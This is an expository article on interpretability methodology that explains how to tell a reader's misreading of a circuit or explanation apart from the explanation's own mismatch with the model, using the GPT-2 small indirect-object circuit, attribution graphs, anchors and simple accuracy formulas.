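# Separating Reader Error from Explanation Incompleteness in Tests of Understanding

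## Why can a reader who understands an explanation still predict the model wrongly?

In a comprehension test in neural network research, a reader studies an explanation of a model and then answers questions about it, usually by predicting the model's outputs on given inputs. Researchers have mostly used these tests to judge explanations, reasoning that a good explanation lets people predict well. They can also use the tests to judge readers. In both uses, a wrong prediction is ambiguous, because the reader may have misunderstood a good explanation or fully understood one that does not fit the model.

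The explanations discussed here come mainly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. These explanations are usually circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes circuits for a whole capability, which should hold across a set of similar inputs, from circuits that trace the model's decision on a single input.

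### A circuit and how researchers test it

The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

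Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural continuation is "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

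The published circuit carries out this procedure with 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on a signal that the name has already occurred, and where. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to direct the Name Mover Heads away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, so the output is "Mary". The other classes include heads that detect the repetition by another route, backups that take over when the main Name Movers fail, and Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the model less likely to output the name they attend to.

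Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with a fixed value, an average or a value from another run, and observing how the rest of the model behaves. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can also disrupt later components that depend on the replaced component's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. These averages preserve information about the grammar but remove information about which name occurs twice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take replacement values from a second run of the model on a corrupted sentence, for example one in which "Sally" replaces the second "John". They call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task as before when values from the corrupted run replace all activity outside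 the circuit. More generally, a faithfulness score is any measure of how closely a circuit or other explanation reproduces the model's behaviour or inner workings. Task performance is normally averaged over many sentences, so a circuit can score well and still produce different outputs from the model on particular sentences.

### What the reader receives

Most readers see a circuit as a diagram or a prose description, not as a list of heads. Wang and colleagues drew the IOI circuit as a diagram, with the words of the sentence down one side, a box for each class of heads, and arrows showing which positions each class reads from and writes to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a prose description of the same circuit by the language model GPT-5, in which name movers copy names late in the network, S-inhibition heads suppress the subject, and more general heads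 earlier on supply them.

A third form is the attribution graph, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds for one prompt at a time. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a component made of "features", units that tend to correspond to concepts a person can recognise. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. A full graph is too large to view, so an algorithm prunes it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the researchers then group similar features by hand into a simplified diagram. The reader studies this diagram, and the substitution, pruning and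 grouping used to make it can each add to the mismatch between explanation and model.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave the basic task its name, forward simulation. People receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A reader given an IOI sentence should therefore predict how GPT-2 small will complete it, even if a different completion makes more sense.

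In the counterfactual variant, as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, people work out what to change in an input to obtain a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the task because creative edits are hard to collect in quantity. Their readers see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output on a changed version of the input. An IOI reader might learn that the model completed the sentence above with "Mary", and then predict its completion when Mary does the giving, as in "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The published procedure implies "John". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use this version with another language model as the predictor. It predicts with and without the explanation, and they attribute the difference in accuracy to the explanation.

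### Three answers to every item

Suppose a reader who can repeat the IOI procedure correctly is tested on the original sentence, "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". She finds the names, discards "John", and answers "Mary". If GPT-2 small gives "John" the higher logit on this sentence, an examiner who marks against the model's output will mark her wrong, even though she did not misread the explanation.

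GPT-2 small occasionally behaves this way. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traces one prompt on which the model prefers the repeated name Courtney to Sara, and another on which it prefers Vanessa to Katie. With the rest of the model ablated, the published circuit picks Sara and Katie, and it also fails to reproduce most of the model's other errors. A reader who fully understood that circuit would have predicted the model's answers to both prompts wrongly.

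Every item has three answers. The reader's answer is what the reader predicts, the explanation's answer is what the explanation implies, and the model's answer is what the model does. When only two names are possible, there are four cases, because either all three answers agree or exactly one of them differs from the other two.

| Reader's answer | Explanation's answer | Model's answer | What happened |
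|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | Mary | Read rightly, and the explanation holds |
| Mary | Mary | John | Read rightly, but the explanation is false of the model here |
| John | Mary | Mary | Misread, and wrong |
| John | Mary | John | Misread, but right by luck or outside knowledge |

Full agreement on "Mary" is the best outcome, but it is weak evidence because any English speaker would complete the sentence with "Mary" without reading any explanation.

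If the reader and the explanation both give "Mary" but the model outputs "John", the item is divergent, meaning that the explanation's answer differs from the model's. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example with a different kind of explanation, in which the model explains its own answer in words. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader who understands this explanation will expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

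A reader who remembers the IOI procedure backwards, as "copy the name that occurs twice", will answer "John". If the model outputs "Mary", she is rightly marked wrong, but if the model happens to output "John", she gets a point despite her mistake.

A reader can also earn that point through outside knowledge, and the label "misread" then fits badly. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small fails far more often when the object that changes hands is "the keys", a detail the published procedure doesn't cover. A reader who knows this may follow the procedure perfectly, reach "Mary", and answer "John" instead. Her answers look just like those of the reader who had the procedure backwards. She may also be wrong that the model will write "John", because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let it write freely and counted any word other than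 the right name as a failure. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, compare only the logits of the two names. Instructions can reduce the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues told their participants to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only for what it left out.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the reader's prediction, the answer the explanation implies, and the model's actual answer can all differ. This happens when the explanation is wrong about the model and the reader also misreads it.

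For some items, the explanation gives no answer. Take "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", which follows a pattern that Wang and colleagues devised to mislead the model. Both names occur twice, so the procedure discards both and has nothing left to output. On a silent item like this, the reader can apply the procedure correctly only if she is allowed to write that no answer follows. Chen and colleagues call such inputs "unsimulatable" and exclude them when they calculate how often people's inferences match the model.

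People can disagree about which items an explanation gives no prediction for. In that work, one explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys have a shorter average lifespan. Some participants thought they could infer from this how the model would compare turtles with sharks, since it showed the method, while others thought they could not, since it gave no lifespan for either animal. Whether an explanation gives a prediction also depends on its form. The three-step procedure yields no name for the sentence about tired Mary, but the circuit, run with everything else ablated, still computes a logit for each name.

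### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

An explanation that does not match the model may be incomplete because it omits causes of the model's behavior, or wrong because it states causes that do not affect that behavior.

The IOI procedure is incomplete. It mentions only names, but Zhang and colleagues trace errors like the choice of Courtney partly to the object word, which alters the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads so that the Name Movers shift their attention towards the repeated name. In the Katie example, heads in the first layer change how the model represents "Katie" before later heads search for it. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and wrote that they did not understand the effect of the MLPs, or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. Attribution graphs are also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed,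 so their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Barez and colleagues treat such incompleteness as a general limitation of the field, since an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute.

GPT-5 misstated the paper it was summarising when it wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit at the final position. In the account of Wang and colleagues, those heads redirect the attention of the Name Movers. Both versions imply "Mary", so an ordinary prediction item would never expose the error. A cruder falsehood, such as "the model copies the first name in the sentence", also implies "Mary" for the running example. But when the first name is the repeated one, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it implies "John", while the published procedure still implies "Mary".

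The boundary between the two faults depends on how much an explanation claims. "The model outputs the name that occurs once" is false of GPT-2 small if it means that the model always does so. "These heads push the output towards the name that occurs once" can be true even when the model outputs "John", because another influence outweighed the push. But this weaker claim implies an output only if the reader also assumes that nothing else matters, and she has to assume this when a test requires a prediction.

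Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two must differ on some inputs. Their outputs may still match on those inputs, since different reasoning can lead to the same output. They propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

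### Faithfulness and understanding

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. It is a property of the explanation and doesn't depend on whether a reader understands it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could predict anything from them. A reader can also fully understand an explanation that is false.

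Researchers disagree about whether readers' scores can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) presents simulation tests as a way to learn this through the mental model people form from the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reject using people's performance to judge faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling when to trust the model, even though the highlights would show nothing about how it computes.

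Their example concerns trust in answers, and a test that asks for specific outputs on new inputs is harder to pass with such a trick. The objection still holds for IOI, where a reader can score well using common sense alone. A high score supports the explanation only if readers used it to get their answers, and readers can be faulted for a low score only on items where the explanation's answer matched the model's. To check either condition, an examiner must know the explanation's answer to each item independently of what any test-taker wrote.

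## How can we establish what the explanation itself predicts?

An explanation key lists the answer that the explanation implies for each test item, or "no answer" where it implies none. The examiner has to write the key without looking at the model's outputs, because adjusting it to fit them would hide the items where the explanation is wrong. To find these answers, the examiner can run the circuit, rewrite the description as a program, ask trained annotators what the description entails, or rely on expert or AI readers. These methods can disagree on an item, partly because running the circuit bypasses the description that the reader studied.

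### Running the circuit

To run a circuit on a test sentence, the examiner ablates the rest of the model and takes the token with the highest logit as the circuit's answer.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for the IOI circuit one sentence at a time. They took the replacement values from the model's run on a second sentence, the patch input, and measured how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token lay from the model's. They sampled a million pairs of test sentence and patch input, then examined the ten worst. When the two sentences shared a place and an object, the average mismatch was roughly a tenth of the mismatch in the ten worst pairs. In all ten, the model preferred the right name and the circuit repeated the name of the giver.

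In one of these sentences, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and then "Steven gave a kiss to". This is the running example with Alicia in Mary's place and Steven in John's. The published procedure discards "Steven", the name that occurs twice, and leaves "Alicia", which is also the model's answer. The ablated circuit outputs "Steven" with a logit of 20.1, and no other token gets above 14.7. An examiner who used the circuit's output as the answer key would mark a reader wrong for answering "Alicia", even though the reader had applied the description correctly and predicted the model's answer.

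The circuit's answer also depends on the patch input. In one example, Justin gives a kiss and the right answer is "Erica". The circuit's top token was "them" with one unrelated patch sentence and "Erica" with another. An answer key built this way is therefore only as definite as the replacement rule, and the choice of rule also changes faithfulness scores. An examiner could run each item with many patch inputs and keep only the items with a stable answer.

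Sometimes the ablation itself produces the circuit's answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on 200 sentences in which both names occur twice, like the earlier one about tired Mary. The procedure gives no answer for such sentences, but the circuit chose the equivalent of "Mary" almost every time, and by a wider margin than the full model. They traced this to the ablation, which cuts every route from the names to the Duplicate Token Heads except the one from the second "John". The S-Inhibition Heads then always steer attention away from John, whereas in the full model one of them divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Because the circuit's "Mary" is a by-product of the ablation, it would be a mistake to enter it in the key as something the explanation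 implies.

Attribution graphs are harder to run because each one covers a single prompt. On that prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make their substitute model's output match the original's exactly. For a new prompt, an examiner would have to run the full substitute without those corrections. In their tests on an 18-layer model, the uncorrected substitute's top token matched the original's on half of the prompts, after excluding prompts that were easy for the original. The full substitute also has millions of features, while the reader has seen a diagram with a few boxes.

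### Turning the description into a program

The IOI procedure is easy to write as a program. The program outputs "Alicia" for the hospital sentence and nothing for the sentence about tired Mary. Everyone who runs it gets the same answer key, but the programmer may have to make decisions that the description leaves open.

Nainani and colleagues also tested sentences in which Mary occurs three times and John twice. A literal version of the program drops both names and outputs nothing. They took the description to mean that the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, so that it outputs "John". Both are reasonable ways to code a description that was written for sentences with a single repeated name.

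| Sentence | Program | Ablated circuit | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alicia once, Steven twice, with a kiss | Alicia | Steven | Alicia |
| Mary twice, John twice | No answer | Mary | Mary, with about 89% of the probability the two names share |
| Mary three times, John twice | No answer, or John if only the most frequent name goes | Mary | Mary on average, by a smaller margin |

An examiner can go further and write a causal model, a program whose intermediate steps stand for particular parts of the network. Such a model also implies what should happen when an experimenter changes one of those parts. This can distinguish descriptions that agree on every ordinary sentence, such as the original account of the S-Inhibition Heads and GPT-5's misstatement of it. Suppose an experimenter fixes the Name Movers' attention on "Mary" and removes the S-Inhibition Heads. The output should not change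 if those heads work by redirecting the Name Movers, but John's logit should rise if they lower it directly, as GPT-5 wrote.

A program also needs a statement of which inputs the description applies to. The clearest evidence on this comes from work on classifiers, not circuits. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a classifier's decision with an if-then rule called an anchor. For example, if a review contains the words "not" and "bad", the model will almost certainly classify it as positive. The paper compares anchors with LIME, an older method that gives each feature a weight for or against the decision but does not state which inputs those weights hold for.

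Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied anchor and LIME explanations mechanically to three datasets on income, reoffending and loans. The anchor user made a prediction only when the rule's conditions held, and was right 93 to 99.7 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the classifier. For LIME, the researchers had to invent the user's behaviour. One LIME user applied the weights to every input and was right 66 to 81 percent of the time. Another made a prediction only above a confidence threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test data to match the anchor user's accuracy. No real user could do this. Both LIME users had the same explanations, so their answers differed only because of a rule the researchers had added.

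A person need not write the program. Some experiments have one AI agent write a rule and another apply it.

### The gap between the description and the circuit

A reader's answer can differ from the model's because the reader misunderstands the description, the description misstates what the circuit does, or the circuit fails to reproduce the model. On the hospital sentence, the reader answers "Alicia", as the description predicts, but the circuit outputs "Steven" and the model outputs "Alicia". The errors in the description and the circuit cancel out, so comparing the reader's answer with the model's reveals neither.

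A test of reading should therefore use an answer key made from the description, because the description is what the reader saw. If the description's answer then differs from the model's, the circuit's own output can show whether the circuit was already wrong or whether the description misrepresents a good circuit.

Bad descriptions of good components seem to be common. Ameisen and colleagues write that their interpretations of features are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when the features are active. They could check their labels for addition by running every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A reader with the wrong label would still predict correctly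 that 36 plus 59 ends in 5, but would wrongly predict that the same feature is active for 27 plus 58.

The label "say 'during'" has a similar problem. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The label covers a family of narrower features, and it doesn't tell a reader which of them will be active on a new prompt. The simplified diagrams also leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem, so the researchers chose not to measure whether the displayed parts are sufficient to produce the output.

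In 2026, several researchers tried to automate the step from circuit to words. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, turned six heads of the IOI circuit into short explanations, using either a fixed template or a language model. The language model's explanations scored 99 percent for quality and the template's 60 percent. But the five quality criteria measure form, such as whether an explanation names the heads, quotes attention percentages and mentions both characters, and no human readers took part. The faithfulness figures depend only on which heads a sentence cites, so a clear sentence and a garbled one that cite the same heads would score the same. An explanation that one head gives 66.5 percent of its attention to Mary in a particular sentence also implies little about any other sentence.

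*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the gap. The system sorts the neurons in an attribution graph into groups with similar roles, and a language model writes a label for each group. Another model is given only the label and some text, and predicts how strongly each input word activates the group or how strongly the group promotes each possible next token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

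One study compared human labels with automatic ones for eight groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. For effects on the output, the human labels averaged 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. For responses to the input, the averages were about 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic labels may have scored higher on output effects partly because the system writes several labels for each group and keeps the one with the best score. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a label is bad, because the predicting model may have misread it. Even perfect labels describe only the parts of a circuit, so they don't guarantee that a reader can work out the final answer from them.

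Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method: GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of the individual features and sorts the features into labelled groups. On 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, which is evidence that the label picked out something the model under study uses. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. Automated labelling costs 3 to 61 cents a graph and replaces one or two hours of a researcher's time, but it has not yet solved the problem that Ameisen and colleagues met when they studied addition.

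### Asking trained annotators

Many verbal explanations are too loose to turn into code, especially when they depend on everyday knowledge, but people can judge what follows from them. Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of key for language models' explanations of their own answers. Researchers have not yet tried it on an explanation of a circuit, but the procedure does not depend on where the explanation came from.

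One method represents what a person infers from an explanation as a function *h*. For each new question, *h* gives either a possible answer or a special value meaning "cannot tell". An annotator determines this value by reading the original question, the model's answer and the explanation, and judging whether they entail an answer to the new question. The explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails "yes" to the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks, because annotators may add the common knowledge that pigs are omnivores. If the explanation were "omnivores can eat meat", the value for the same question would be "cannot tell".

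They then calculate two measures over the questions for which *h* gives an answer:

- precision = the share of these questions on which *h* and the model give the same answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

Precision is the same as item agreement (*f*) on the items that are not silent, provided the annotators read the explanation correctly. If they misread it, their error counts against the explanation. Generality is higher for explanations that apply to more varied questions. In the paper's data, generality had almost no correlation with precision, so an explanation that applied widely was no more likely to be right.

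The quality of the key depends on the annotators. They had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly on an entry exam, and the researchers answered their questions as they worked. Three annotators judged each item. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.504 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, and 0.265 on a task about which of two replies people prefer. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If annotators had used "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" equally often, these values would mean that two of them agreed on about two-thirds of the StrategyQA items and about half of the preference items.

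On the preference task, the answer key is a weak basis for marking a reader wrong, because a reader who disagrees with it may be siding with one trained annotator against another. Dropping the disputed items would make the key more reliable, but the test would then cover only the parts of the explanation that are easy to interpret.

There is good evidence that the annotators did use the explanations. When Chen and colleagues made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally got right, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Precision would not have fallen so far if the annotators had ignored the explanations and relied on their own knowledge.

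Another difficulty is deciding whose knowledge to use for what an explanation leaves unstated. If a model's other answers show that it does not treat pigs as omnivores, it can answer "no" to the chopsticks question without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues used human knowledge because checking the model's knowledge for every item would take too long. Some of the mismatches they count therefore come from differences in background knowledge, and in those cases what the explanation does state may be accurate.

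#### Answers that are not a single word

This method assumes that the explanation picks out one answer, but even some circuit descriptions do not. Another published circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15" with a later year. For this sentence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the model's top completion was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both fit the description, so a fair answer key has to accept any later year.

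Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to free text in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Their *h* gives a set of acceptable outputs. Nobody can list every acceptable summary of a news story, so they split the explanation into small units, such as "mentions the key event". A new input counts as answerable if it contains everything the explanation refers to. Precision is the share of the expected units that appear in the model's output.

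This worked well for news summaries. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations correctly 96 percent of the time, 74 of 76 new inputs were answerable, and precision was between 0.81 and 0.89. For medical advice, it split only 57 percent correctly, 52 of 90 inputs were answerable, and precision was between 0.51 and 0.59. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model, because outputs that it wrote with the explanation in view scored 1.00. But a model copying from an explanation will probably reproduce the wrongly extracted units along with the right ones, so this check does not rule out that a faulty key lowered the medical scores.

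Annotators agreed more on the medical task (kappa 0.73 to 0.76) than on the news task (0.35 to 0.71). However, annotators can agree closely on whether a unit appears in a text even if it was the wrong unit to look for.

### Expert and AI reference readers

An examiner can also give the description and the test items to a few trusted readers and use their majority answer to each item as the answer key. Unlike ordinary annotators, these readers can discuss the items they disagree on. For a circuit, interpretability researchers are the obvious choice because they already know what an attention head is. But they may also know how GPT-2 small behaves, and could answer from memory without noticing.

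AI readers cost less than human ones, and the evidence on them again comes from explanations in words. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on the preference task, very close to the annotators' agreement with each other. GPT-3.5's agreement was 0.339 and 0.058. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 in place of people on the preference task, so the precision of 85 to 93 percent they report there depends on GPT-4's reading of the explanations. However, matching people who often disagree among themselves is a low standard, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was right on the items where it differed from them.

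AI readers are also likely to share a bias on the IOI task. Like people, they can answer "Mary" from common sense, and the original paper may have been in their training data. Reversing the description would expose this bias. Given the false procedure "output the name that occurs twice", a reference reader that uses only the description should answer "John". A reader that still answers "Mary" is not useful for building a key, even if it agrees closely with the others.

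### Silent items, precision and coverage

Test items that the explanation doesn't settle are common even when the examiner tries to avoid them. Chen and colleagues asked language models to write questions that the explanations would answer, and on StrategyQA the annotators could infer an answer to fewer than 59 percent of them. A reader who must answer an unsettled item can only guess, and the examiner cannot tell a guess from a misreading.

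When readers can decline to answer, one score is not enough. Ribeiro and colleagues use coverage and precision. An anchor's coverage is the probability that its conditions hold for an input, and its precision is the probability that the model gives the stated output when they do. Greater precision usually means less coverage, because adding conditions makes a rule apply to fewer inputs, as *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper on anchors, notes. Coverage measures how many inputs an explanation applies to, while Chen and colleagues' generality measures how varied those inputs are. A rule could cover thousands of nearly identical sentences and still have very low generality.

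An anchor with 95 percent precision still allows exceptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that any anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative about a model that could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a model can behave in any way and still meet the required precision. The anchor is informative if the tree's depth is limited. The key can still list the anchor's output as the best prediction for each item, but the anchor does not strictly entail it.

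In their user study, 26 students with some training in machine learning predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing one or two explanations. The researchers told them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is the share of items on which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that matched the model. These are the results for the income data:

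| Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% |

After seeing one anchor, the students made far fewer predictions and got all of them right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made more predictions than with no explanation, and almost a third were wrong. On one of two image question-answering tasks, their precision was 57.5 percent with LIME and 61.5 percent with no explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people can tell when an anchor applies but often can't tell when a LIME explanation does.

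With two anchors, precision on the income data fell to 87.4 percent, slightly below LIME's. Students may have misread the rules and applied them to people they did not cover, or the model's predictions may not have followed the rules on some items. Anchors are simple enough that a computer could check whether each one applied to an item and what it implied. Marking the students' answers against those results would have shown which happened, but the published scores compare the answers only with the model's predictions.

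## How much of a low score is due to the reader and how much to the explanation?

When a study reports only how often readers matched the model, an examiner also needs to know how often the explanation matches the model to work out how many mismatches are due to the reader and how many to the explanation. The examiner must also make an assumption about whether readers go wrong on the same items as the explanation.

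### Items with two possible answers

Reading accuracy (*u*) is the share of test items on which the reader's answer matches the explanation's. Item agreement (*f*) is the share on which the explanation's answer matches the model's. Prediction accuracy (*A*), the figure most studies report, is the share on which the reader's answer matches the model's.

Suppose every item has two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John", and the explanation always implies one of them. A reader can then match the model in two ways. She can read the explanation correctly on an item where it holds, or she can misread it on an item where it fails, so that the two errors cancel out. If she misreads divergent items no more and no less often than the others, the first happens on a share *uf* of the items and the second on a share (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*). Adding them gives

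*A* = *uf* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)

A careful reader with *u* = 0.9 and an explanation with *f* = 0.8 produce *A* = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A weaker reader with *u* = 0.8 and a better explanation with *f* = 0.9 also produce 0.74. Swapping *u* and *f* never changes *A*, so we cannot tell from prediction accuracy alone whether the reader or the explanation was the weaker one. For the same reason, a study that compares explanations by their readers' accuracy may give the same score to one that is clear but often wrong about the model and one that is accurate but hard to follow.

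A perfect reader has *u* = 1 and scores *f*. On the yes/no explanations that Chen and colleagues found to be 83.4 percent precise, this reader would lose about a sixth of the marks. When *f* is below 50 percent, better readers score lower. On the explanations that argued for the answer the model had not chosen, a perfect reader would score 38.2 percent, while a reader who took every explanation to mean its opposite would score 61.8 percent.

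Prediction accuracy can still be used to rank readers who saw the same explanation, provided *f* is above 0.5 and the errors are independent, but it understates the differences between them. At *f* = 0.8, a gap of ten percentage points in reading accuracy becomes a gap of six in prediction accuracy.

### Correcting for the explanation

An examiner who knows *A* and *f* can solve the formula for the reader:

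*u* = (*A* + *f* − 1) / (2*f* − 1)

If a reader scores 0.68 and the explanation matches the model on 0.8 of the items, then *u* = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. She misread a fifth of the items but predicted wrongly on almost a third.

An examiner who has an explanation key and the reader's individual answers can count how often the two agree and doesn't need this correction. The correction is useful for published studies that report only *A*, or when the examiner has measured *f* on a different sample of items. It requires *f* to be measured item by item, so an average faithfulness score for a circuit is not enough.

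The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 2*f* − 1 multiplies the uncertainty in *A* by 1/(2*f* − 1). The table gives the number of items needed to estimate one reader's *u* to within ±0.1 with 95 percent confidence when its true value is 0.8. The items are assumed to come at random from a large pool in which *f* is known exactly.

| Item agreement (*f*) | Uncertainty in *A* multiplied by | Items needed |
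|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | about 60 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | about 115 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | about 230 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | about 570 |
| 0.6 | 5 | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 | no estimate possible | none suffices |

At *f* = 0.5 the formula gives *A* = 0.5 however often the reader misreads the explanation, because each misreading is as likely to gain a mark as to lose one. Few people would take a test of 2,400 items, so the correction is of little use for judging individuals when the explanation matches the model only 60 percent of the time. Pooling many readers' answers can still give a usable average.

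Errors in *f* also change the calculated *u*. In the example with *A* = 0.68, an examiner who believed *f* was 0.75 would calculate *u* = 0.86, and one who believed it was 0.85 would calculate *u* = 0.76, so overrating the explanation makes this reader look worse.

### More than two answers

With *K* possible answers, a misreading on a divergent item no longer guarantees a match. The reader and the model have both departed from the explanation's answer, but each has *K* − 1 other answers to go to. If the reader's errors scatter evenly over them, the two coincide once in *K* − 1 times:

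*A* = *uf* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*) / (*K* − 1)

Solving for the reader gives *u* = ((*K* − 1)*A* + *f* − 1) / (*Kf* − 1), so uncertainty in *A* is multiplied by (*K* − 1)/(*Kf* − 1). With *f* = 0.6, that factor is about 2.1 for four options, compared with 5 for two. Extra options help because fewer misreadings earn a mark by accident. But *u* and *f* remain interchangeable in the formula, so we can't tell from *A* whether the reader or the explanation caused a low score unless we also know *f*.

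Wrong answers are often not scattered evenly. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, but on an IOI sentence a reader who does not answer "Mary" will almost certainly answer "John", and the model usually will too. The two-option formula describes that test better than one with *K* in the tens of thousands.

Right-or-wrong marking can also hide real differences between groups when a question has many possible answers, because most people score near the bottom. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares an AI player would take next in a four-in-a-row game. They propose partial credit based on the AI player's own ratings of the moves, so that predicting its second choice earns more than predicting its worst. This measures how far a prediction was from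 the model's choice, but it doesn't separate the reader's errors from the explanation's, because predictions are still scored against the model.

### When the errors coincide

The analysis so far assumes that the reader's errors and the explanation's errors are independent. Suppose *u* and *f* are both 0.8 on a two-option test of 100 items. The reader misreads 20 items and the explanation fails on 20, but her score depends heavily on how many items are in both groups.

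| Overlap between the errors | Both right | Only the reader errs | Only the explanation errs | Both err | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| As expected by chance | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Complete | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

For any two-option test, *A* can range from |*u* + *f* − 1|, when the errors overlap as little as possible, to 1 − |*u* − *f*|, when they overlap as much as possible. If *u* and *f* are 0.9 and 0.8, the range is 0.7 to 0.9, and independent errors give a score of 0.74, near the lower limit. With more than two options, the upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit becomes *u* + *f* − 1, or zero if that is negative.

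The same limits show how much the correction depends on assuming that the errors are independent. Under that assumption, a reader who scores 0.68 with an explanation at *f* = 0.8 has a reading accuracy of *u* = 0.8. Without it, *u* could be anything from 0.48 to 0.88. Either way, she did not read perfectly, since a perfect reader would have scored exactly 0.8.

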